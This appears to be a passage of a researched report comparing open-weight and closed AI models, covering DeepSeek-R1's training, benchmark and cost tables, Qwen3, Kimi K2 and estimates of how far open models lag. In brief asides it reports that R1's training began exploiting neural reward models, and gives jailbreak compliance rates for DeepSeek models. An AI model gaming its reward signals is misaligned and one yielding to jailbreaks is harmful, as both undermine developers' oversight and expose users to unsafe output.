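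R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version of the paper, from January 2025, reported 71.0% at the end of training.) When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%. Answers grew longer during training, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Both accuracy and length jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

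### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. It was also weak at following instructions and at general writing. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It fine-tuned the V3 base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most of them began as R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and other DeepSeek models then rewrote.
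2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept the good ones and fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, such as writing and translation.
4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The last stage relied partly on rewards from neural networks that judged the answers. DeepSeek used those rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to exploit them.

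The readable examples lowered AIME accuracy at first, from R1-Zero's 77.9% to 59.0% after the first stage, but it recovered to 79.8% in the finished R1. On GPQA Diamond, R1 never regained R1-Zero's 75.8% and finished at 71.5%. Most of the benefit was in general usefulness. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another model judges answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested both models independently and found almost no difference in reasoning, with R1-Zero scoring 14% and R1 15% on the first version of the puzzles.

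### R1 against o1

By the time R1 came out, OpenAI had replaced o1-preview with the full o1. DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. It used OpenAI's published scores because it had trouble accessing o1 from China. The o1-preview scores below come from OpenAI's September announcement.

| Benchmark | o1-preview | o1 (December) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
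| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 1,134 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | – | 48.9% | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | – | 61.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 47.0% | 24.9% | 30.1% |

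R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and came close to it in programming contests, the kinds of task DeepSeek had trained it on most heavily. It clearly trailed o1 in code editing and factual knowledge. DeepSeek said R1's progress in software engineering was limited because slow tests had prevented much reinforcement learning on those tasks. R1 still scored seven points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, but both R1 and o1 scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model.

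The 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1 is one of several possible measures of R1's lag. On AIME, R1 scored far higher than o1-preview and matched a version of o1 released only 34 days earlier. Another open-weight model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, had already passed o1-preview's AIME score with 50.0% when it was released in late November 2024. But it scored only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, where even R1 was slightly below o1-preview.

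R1's score on the 2024 AIME might also have reflected contamination, since V3's training data runs to July 2024 and the problems were public by then. DeepSeek removed text that shared runs of ten words or symbols with the test questions, but acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME took place after R1's release, so it is a better test. R1 solved an average of 11.3 of the 15 problems and o1 solved 12.0, while V3 solved 3.3 and GPT-4o solved 2.0. V3's success rate was much lower than on the 2024 problems, but R1's was only about five percentage points lower and remained close to o1's.

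Human voters also rated the two models about equally. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. That ranking adjusted for the length and formatting of the answers.

The models differed more in their safeguards. DeepSeek tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of these prompts and o1 to 12.1%. On DeepSeek's service, a separate filter cut R1's figure to 4.3%, but people who run the downloaded weights have no such filter unless they add one.

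### Smaller models trained on R1's outputs

DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1. It made them by fine-tuning existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. It did no reinforcement learning on them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% |
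| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |

Even the 7-billion-parameter model, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, beat o1-preview's AIME score. But none of the distilled models matched o1-preview on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. The smallest was three times as accurate as GPT-4o on AIME but much worse on science questions, so its mathematics score is a poor measure of its general ability.

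DeepSeek tested whether a small model could reach the same level without R1's help by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the version distilled from R1. Distilling a strong reasoning model took less computing power and worked better than repeating its training at a smaller scale. Because DeepSeek released R1's weights under the permissive MIT licence, any developer could now distil it.

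### What the published costs include

The widely quoted training cost of about $5.6 million is for V3. DeepSeek later published a separate figure of $294,000 for turning V3's base model into R1. It calculated both figures by multiplying chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H800.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
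| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

These are the costs of the final training runs. DeepSeek states that V3's figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. R1's figure likewise omits the distilled models and DeepSeek's preparatory trials on a 30-billion-parameter model with older A100 chips. Neither figure includes salaries or the upfront cost of buying the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3, because both are based on rental prices. The 5,000 hours for V3's post-training also look too few to cover the development of the internal R1 model that supplied some of its training data.

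The figures are still useful for estimating what another company would spend to repeat the final runs once it knew the recipe. They are much less useful for estimating what DeepSeek spent to find the recipe, and they cannot be fairly compared with o1's costs, which OpenAI has not published.

### Why the lag was so short

The method was young, so OpenAI had not had long to extend its lead. OpenAI's graphs showed accuracy still rising as it added more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had published GRPO, its reinforcement learning algorithm, months before o1-preview, but the early results were modest. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. OpenAI's announcement showed that much larger gains were possible. The 4.3-month lag is measured from o1-preview's release, so it excludes the time OpenAI had already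 spent working on the method in private.

Adding reinforcement learning to an existing model also took little compute. Turning V3's base model into R1 took about 5% as many chip hours as training V3. So a company that already had a strong base model could produce a reasoning model in weeks, whereas matching GPT-4 had meant training a large new model from scratch.

R1's low cost depended on that base model. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a general 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model made no real progress on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion or more parameters improved substantially. R1's success therefore depended on V3, on which most of the money had been spent.

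Finally, answers to mathematics and programming problems are easy to check, so DeepSeek could generate millions of attempts and grade them automatically, without paying experts to write solutions or seeing OpenAI's hidden chains of thought. Where automatic checking was slow or impossible, as in software engineering and open-ended writing, DeepSeek had to use less reinforcement learning or rely on human-checked examples.

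OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, which would be another reason for the short lag. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it did not include them deliberately. One of its experiments suggests that its reinforcement learning method works without any help from o1. DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1-preview. The model reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. That is a real gain, but the score is still far below R1's, so the experiment cannot show how much V3 may have learned from OpenAI's answers.

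### Was this the smallest lag or the largest?

In 2026, the researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark compared open-weight and closed models across 17 benchmarks and found that the lag was smallest around R1's release and had grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, reports nearly the opposite trend. In its data, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

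The two findings concern different models, V3 and R1, released less than four weeks apart. V3 was not a reasoning model, so the lag could have been long when V3 came out and then dropped sharply with R1. But a peak of 9.8 months looks too high. It implies that Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, was at least as good as V3. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3 Opus scored slightly below Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 beat on nearly all of DeepSeek's tests. The lag would be about 7.5 months if GPT-4o were the first closed model at V3's level, or about six months if it were Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

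The index probably exaggerates the lag because it applies the difficult tests of 2026 to models from 2023 and 2024. Those models all score low, so small differences can decide which closed model counts as the first to match V3. The ordering of the weakest models is noisy, according to the analysis itself. But DeepSeek's choice of tests leans towards mathematics and programming, which may overstate V3's ability.

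There is good evidence that the lag at R1's release was very short in mathematics and contest programming, but that evidence does not extend to every skill. R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 38.2%. By that measure, the best new open-weight model still trailed a closed model released more than eight months earlier.

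## February to December 2025: Qwen, Kimi and the three-month estimate

After DeepSeek-R1, Chinese companies published most of the year's strongest open-weight models, and Meta, whose Llama models had led for much of 2024, fell well behind. On the ECI, the lag grew from about one month when R1 came out in January 2025 to just over three months when Alibaba updated Qwen3 in July, and to more than seven months by December.

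### The year's releases on one scale

The scores below come from Epoch AI's May 2026 table. The last column shows the number of months since the release of the first closed model with at least the same score.

| Model | Developer | Release (2025) | ECI | First closed model at that level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January | 139.9 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 1.1 |
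| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 5 April | 133.1 | o1-preview (12 September 2024) | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 29 April | 139.7 | o1 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May update | DeepSeek | 28 May | 142.2 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 12 July | 140.6 | o1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July update | Alibaba | 25 July | 145.8 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 August | 140.8 | o1 | 7.6 |
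| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November | 145.6 | o3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |

Only R1, its May update, the July Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were each the best open-weight model in the table when they came out, so only their figures are lags in the strict sense. The July Qwen3 cut the lag from 7.2 months to 3.3. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not shorten it. It scored slightly higher than the July Qwen3 but slightly lower than OpenAI's o3, so the lag was still measured from o3's release in April.

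These jumps depend on small differences in score. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, scored one point above DeepSeek-V3.2. If a one-point difference counts as a tie, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 4.8 months behind instead of 7.5. The gap in scores is less sensitive to such differences. From late July to the start of December, the best open-weight score in the table rose by less than a point, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top closed score to 153.5, leaving a gap of seven points.

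### How Meta lost the open-weight lead

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two sizes, Scout with 109 billion parameters and Maverick with 400 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 17 billion parameters per token, whereas Llama 3.1 was dense. Epoch AI estimates Maverick's training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventeenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used. Maverick still scored four points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, but it only matched the original DeepSeek-V3, which was more than three months old, and scored almost seven points below R1.

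The weakness was probably not in the base model. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares several base models, before any fine-tuning, on 15 benchmarks. Maverick's base model beat DeepSeek-V3's on seven and lost on eight. But DeepSeek had since built a reasoning model, R1, on its base model, while Meta released none alongside Llama 4.

Nathan Lambert, who works on the OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that the open models people discussed used to be almost always Llamas, but over the following twelve months they all came from China. Researchers who had run their experiments on Llama moved to Qwen. Meta's next flagship in Epoch AI's table, Muse Spark from April 2026, is closed.

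OpenAI also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5. Its ECI of 140.8 is five points below that of the July Qwen3, though its uncertainty interval is unusually wide, from 135.3 to 148.0. Even so, download figures from the US government suggest that people downloaded it more than twice as often in its first month as they had R1.

### Qwen3: two modes in one model

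The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, divided in each layer among 128 experts, of which the router picks eight. It uses 22 billion parameters per token. Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as its predecessor, Qwen2.5. The usual rule of thumb gives its training compute:

6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To get that much text, Alibaba used its earlier models. One extracted text from large numbers of PDF files, and others wrote textbooks, exercises and code. Many developers were also training models with fewer active parameters on more data. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown about threefold a year since 2022.

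Qwen3's main novelty was that a single model could either reason at length or answer at once. Until then, Alibaba's users had to switch between an ordinary model and a separate reasoning model. Alibaba built the combined model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a small set of long worked solutions, which an earlier Qwen reasoning model had written.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
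3. It fine-tuned the result on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. In the examples without, the space for reasoning was present but empty, and a short flag in the request told the model which mode to use.
4. It ran a broader round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

The second stage lasted only 170 training steps, over which accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps, though it started from a model that had been given no examples of long reasoning.

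As a side effect, the third stage enabled the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, which Alibaba had not trained it to do. Users can therefore limit how much the model reasons. At that limit, the software stops the reasoning and inserts a sentence telling the model to answer now. The model's accuracy rose steadily as the limit increased.

For most of the smaller models, Alibaba replaced all four stages with distillation. It first fine-tuned the small models on finished answers, as DeepSeek had with R1. In a second phase, each small model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of a larger Qwen3 model. This corrected the mistakes the small model actually made. Alibaba says distillation gave better results than the four stages, using a tenth of the chip hours. The second phase is hard for an outsider to copy from a closed model, because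 it needs the larger model's probabilities and the outsider sees only its answers. Alibaba had the probabilities because it owned both models.

In the results Alibaba published, Qwen3 did much better in mathematics than in science. It scored 85.7% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.8% for R1. On GPQA Diamond it scored 71.1%, against 71.5% for R1 and 84.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then a month old. On the ECI, the first Qwen3 was also level with R1.

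The July update was a bigger advance. Alibaba went back to separate models for reasoning and quick answers, and the reasoning model scored six ECI points higher than the April version. Epoch AI lists the same size and training compute for both, so the gain probably came from better fine-tuning and reinforcement learning rather than from a new base model.

### Kimi K2: more experts and a new way to train them

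*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. Moonshot AI based the design on DeepSeek-V3 and made changes that its own small-scale experiments supported.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
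| Experts to choose from in each layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |

Choosing 8 experts out of 384 gives a ratio of 48, compared with 32 for DeepSeek-V3. In Moonshot's experiments, a ratio of 48 reached the same training quality with about 13% less compute than a ratio of 32 and 41% less than a ratio of 8. But the model is about 50% larger than with DeepSeek's ratio and needs correspondingly more memory.

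Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens matter for the current one. Doubling their number improved training quality by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but increased the computation needed to process a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%. Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents accumulate very long texts, so Moonshot kept the smaller number of heads.

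The more original change was in the optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights after each training step. Most developers use AdamW, but Bai and colleagues used Muon. In Moonshot's earlier tests, models trained with Muon had learned considerably more from the same data, but training tends to become unstable when the model is large. Each attention head scores every pair of tokens by multiplying a "query" from one by a "key" from the other. In a trial of Muon on a 53-billion-parameter model, the largest of these scores soon passed 1,000, a level that often ruins a training run.

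Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each head after every step. If it is above 100, the software shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys:

shrink factor for each = √(100 ÷ largest score)

If the largest score is 400, the factor is √0.25 = 0.5. The queries and keys are both halved, so their product falls to a quarter, which is 100. Moonshot scales the parts that encode a token's position slightly differently. Heads with normal scores are left unchanged. K2's largest scores stayed at the limit for roughly the first 30% of training, then fell on their own. Training ran for 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in error. Epoch AI estimates that it used 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.

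Moonshot also tried to get more out of each good text by having a language model rewrite it in different styles, because training on the same text many times brings diminishing returns. In one experiment, an early version of K2 correctly answered 23.8% of SimpleQA's factual questions after training ten times on the original texts, and 28.9% after training once on ten rewritten versions of each.

After this pre-training, Moonshot trained K2 to use real and simulated tools. It also used reinforcement learning in which K2 graded its own answers against written criteria, which extended the method to tasks with no single checkable answer. Moonshot reported 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 75.1% on GPQA Diamond, both without long reasoning. Most of the closed models near K2 on the ECI are reasoning models, so a fairer comparison is GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model without built-in reasoning. K2 scored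 almost three points higher than GPT-4.5, which had come out four and a half months earlier.

In November, Kimi K2 Thinking added the reasoning that Kimi K2 lacked and scored five ECI points higher. *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models* reports that it can make hundreds of tool calls in a row, reasoning between them, and that it beat the leading closed models on τ²-Bench Telecom, a test of tool use in customer service. Moonshot fine-tuned it to work with 4-bit weights, which take up about 520 gigabytes, a quarter of what the usual 16-bit weights would need.

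### Epoch AI's October estimate

On 30 October 2025 Epoch AI published the estimate that is widely quoted as "three months". The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Both averages cover January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI measured the lag at each ECI level that both closed and open-weight models had reached, and averaged the results. It counted an open-weight model as caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126.

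An average over almost three years cannot show whether the lag was growing or shrinking. It combines the 14 months that GPT-4 stayed ahead with periods when the lag was close to zero, such as the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The drop from "about a year" in Epoch AI's 2024 study to 3.5 months does not prove that the lag narrowed either, because the studies used different scales and rules.

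The method also leaves out closed models that no open-weight model has yet matched. When Epoch AI published the estimate, the best open-weight model with an ECI score was the May update of R1, at 139.6. OpenAI's o3, released more than six months earlier, had scored 144.2. On central estimates, no open-weight model had reached that level, so the wait to match o3 was not included in the average. If the closed frontier has just moved ahead quickly, an average of completed waits understates the lag.

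The score gap supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that the closed frontier had gained about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, a 7-point gap corresponds to six months. The frontier moved more slowly before September 2024, so the same gap would have meant a longer lag then.

Missing tests had the opposite effect. Epoch AI correctly warned that the gap in October probably looked larger than it was, because newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough results for a score. In the October data, GPT-5 led the best open-weight model by 10.4 points. In the May 2026 table, which includes the July Qwen3, the gap for the same day is only 4.4 points. Kimi K2's score also rose from 134.8 to 140.6 between the two tables, while GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in both. The lag in any one month of 2025 is therefore uncertain by several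 months, and even the average depends on the method. Epoch AI's four-month estimate for early 2026, for example, averages over days instead of score levels.

Lambert gave a longer, less precise estimate in February 2026, writing that the gap was holding steady at about six months. He added that each new open-weight release prompts exaggerated talk of catching up, and he expected the best open models to stay six to nine months behind. Lambert builds open models, and his figures are his own judgement rather than a calculation. He distrusts averaged indices because a good average can hide one very weak result.

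### Models that fit on one graphics card

Anyone can download an open trillion-parameter model, but few people own the hardware to run one. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The estimate was for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters. Epoch compared the models using GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and user votes.

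That delay is surprisingly short for models about a twenty-fifth the size of Kimi K2. Distillation of the kind Alibaba used for its smaller Qwen3 models helps to explain it. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer.

### Tests by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, ran its own comparisons, partly on private benchmarks. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported on three DeepSeek models and four American ones across 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, with the largest leads in software engineering and cyber tasks. A second report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, followed in December. Its results outside cybersecurity,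 in per cent of tasks solved, were:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | Claude Opus 4 (closed) | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 42.6 | 25.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 72.9 | 58.3 |
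| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 |

NIST did not convert these scores into months, but the release dates give rough limits on Kimi K2 Thinking's lag, which varied widely by skill. On software bugs, it scored well below Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released on 22 May, so it was at least five and a half months behind. On science questions, it beat Claude Opus 4 but not GPT-5, so it was at least three months behind. On SMT 2025, it beat every closed model NIST tested. MMLU-Pro is of little use for estimating the lag because the six models' scores lie within five points of each other.

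These scores are comparable only with each other. R1 fixed 25.4% of the software bugs in NIST's tests and 49.2% in DeepSeek's, probably because NIST and DeepSeek used different software to connect the model to the code.

The September report's wording also calls for some caution. The US government had instructed CAISI to assess what it called "adversary AI", and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". That fairly describes the software and cyber results but not the exam questions, where DeepSeek-V3.1 came within about a point of the best American model. The findings on safeguards were more one-sided. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

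### Why a small gap in user votes need not mean a short lag

On 17 July 2025, less than a week after its release, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena and first among open-weight models, based on more than 3,000 votes. On the ECI, it reached a level that a closed model had first reached nearly seven months earlier. The two results are compatible because Arena votes and the ECI measure different things.

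Voters compare answers to their own questions, many of which are easy for any good model. When both answers are right, voters choose by tone, length and layout. A closed model that can also solve much harder problems gains few extra votes unless voters pose such problems and can recognise the better answer.

The rating scale also makes large differences in ability look small. Chatbot Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, where a lead of d points predicts how often the leader wins:

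expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 30 points means that voters prefer the leader 54% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. With 3,000 votes, chance alone can shift a rating by roughly a dozen points in either direction.

Converting a rating gap into a lag also requires knowing how fast the best closed models' ratings are rising. A 30-point gap means a lag of less than two months if the top rating rises by 200 points a year, but six months if it rises by only 60 because voters can no longer easily tell the best models apart.

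## Why followers catch up, and what holds them back

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers of open-weight models have still matched closed models within about one month to a little over a year. They may have done this with less compute because methods keep improving, because closed companies' ideas spread through papers and people, or because they trained on closed models' answers. Some may also have trained on material that resembles the benchmarks, which would shorten the measured lag more than the real one.

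Epoch AI points out that a new method closes a compute gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. If a method halves the compute everyone needs, a company with ten times as much compute as a follower keeps that advantage and can use the saving to build something better. But the follower reaches the leader's old level sooner, so a shared method can shorten the lag without bringing followers closer to overtaking.

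### A simple model of the lag

Suppose a leading company trains a model with C operations, and a follower can afford only C ÷ r. As methods and data improve, the compute needed to reach the leader's level falls g-fold each year, so after t years it is C ÷ gᵗ. The follower catches up when that amount equals its budget:

C ÷ gᵗ = C ÷ r, so gᵗ = r and t = ln r ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's estimates of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 (a speculative figure) and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2.5 give an r of about 11.4. The compute requirement must therefore halve about three and a half times before the follower can meet it.

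| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time for the requirement to halve | Predicted lag for r = 11.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 27 months |
| 16-fold | 3.0 months | 10.5 months |
| 60-fold | 2.0 months | 7 months |

Doubling r adds one halving time to the lag. If GPT-5 used twice as much compute as Epoch AI guesses, the lag at g = 16 rises from 10.5 months to 13.5. That is a fairly small change for a large error. The choice of g matters much more.

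The r in this formula compares the leader's compute for the original model with the follower's compute when it catches up. If r instead compares the two companies' compute budgets on the same day, growth in the follower's budget also shortens the lag. For example, if g is 3 and the follower's compute triples every year, the ratio of the compute needed to the compute the follower has falls ninefold a year, and the lag is 13 months instead of 27.

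### How fast the compute requirement falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study, also led by Ho, of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning.

The 16-fold and 60-fold figures come from an analysis of models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each five-point step on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the author picked out the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through their compute on a logarithmic scale to estimate the yearly fall. The median across the steps was 16-fold a year. An average using weights the author chose by judgement was 57-fold, which the author rounded to 60.

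Critics objected most to how widely the yearly fall varied, from about twofold at one step to 30,000-fold at another, which suggests that a few unusual models determine the result. Ho and colleagues had tried a similar calculation in the paper behind the ECI and got results from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They put it in an appendix because they thought it unreliable. The newer analysis did not rely on the 60-fold figure alone, and its overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

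Another criticism concerned xAI's Grok 3. Many people think it used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, which would make the next model to reach the same score look like a huge advance in efficiency. Leaving out Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the weighted average from 60-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold.

Reasoning models complicate the measurement too, because they save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls 40-fold a year. But Qwen3-30B-A3B writes so much more text per answer that it costs more to run.

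The author and the main critic ended up with fairly similar estimates. Asked how much less compute developers would need by September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, the author predicted 20 times less and the critic about 13 times. Both thought the compute followers need falls faster than threefold a year. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the version of the index they used, so current scores can't be used to check their predictions.

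### Comparing the model with real releases

Rearranging the formula gives the yearly fall implied by r and the number of months a follower took: g = r^(12 ÷ months).

| Closed model | Open-weight model at its level | r | Months between releases | Implied g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Qwen2-72B | 7 | 14.8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V2 | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 4.3 | over 600 |
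| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.6 | 11 | 8.4 | 32 |

Several of these inputs are rough. DeepSeek-V2 was only statistically level with GPT-4. The calculation for R1 uses Epoch AI's guess of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 and assumes o1-preview used the same amount. The last row assumes Kimi K2.6 took as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

GPT-5's row fits the model reasonably well, since the actual 8.4 months lies between the predictions for g = 16 and g = 60. R1's row does not fit, because it would require an efficiency gain of over 600-fold a year, which is not believable. The model assumes that a leader's result is hard to repeat because of the compute it took. But most of o1's estimated compute had gone into its base model, which Epoch AI assumes was GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released GPT-4o eight months before R1. The new part was reinforcement learning, which took little compute for anyone with a good base model.

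The predicted lag of 7 to 10.5 months is also longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives for open-weight models since January 2026. With r = 11.4, a four-month lag would require g to be about 1,500. But the four-month figure counts statistical ties as catching up, and the training compute of the closed models used for comparison is unknown, so r could be quite different from 11.4.

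Even a well-measured g would explain little about why followers catch up, because researchers estimate it from finished models. A developer that trained on a stronger model's answers reaches a given score with less compute of its own, and the estimate does not count the compute that went into the stronger model. Training on material close to the benchmarks also raises the score without adding much compute. The fall in required compute is therefore the combined result of the other causes, of which better algorithms are only one.

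### Published methods and shared weights

Open-weight developers learn a lot from each other. DeepSeek published GRPO and the design of V3, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 on that design. Developers can also use open weights to generate training data without breaking a closed company's terms of service. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained independently but began fine-tuning with data from Kimi K2.5.

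This sharing helps weaker open-weight developers catch up with the best one. It explains less about how the best open-weight developer keeps up with the closed frontier, because closed companies can read the same papers and download the same weights. Closed companies may also benefit more from them, since some methods, including the Transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute the more a company uses, according to Epoch AI.

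Compute-poor companies could in principle invent better methods themselves, and scarcity gives them a reason to try. A failed experiment also costs them less than it costs a company whose training runs are many times larger. But inventing methods takes compute. AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could simply copy what they needed.

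### Knowing that something is possible, and hiring people who know how

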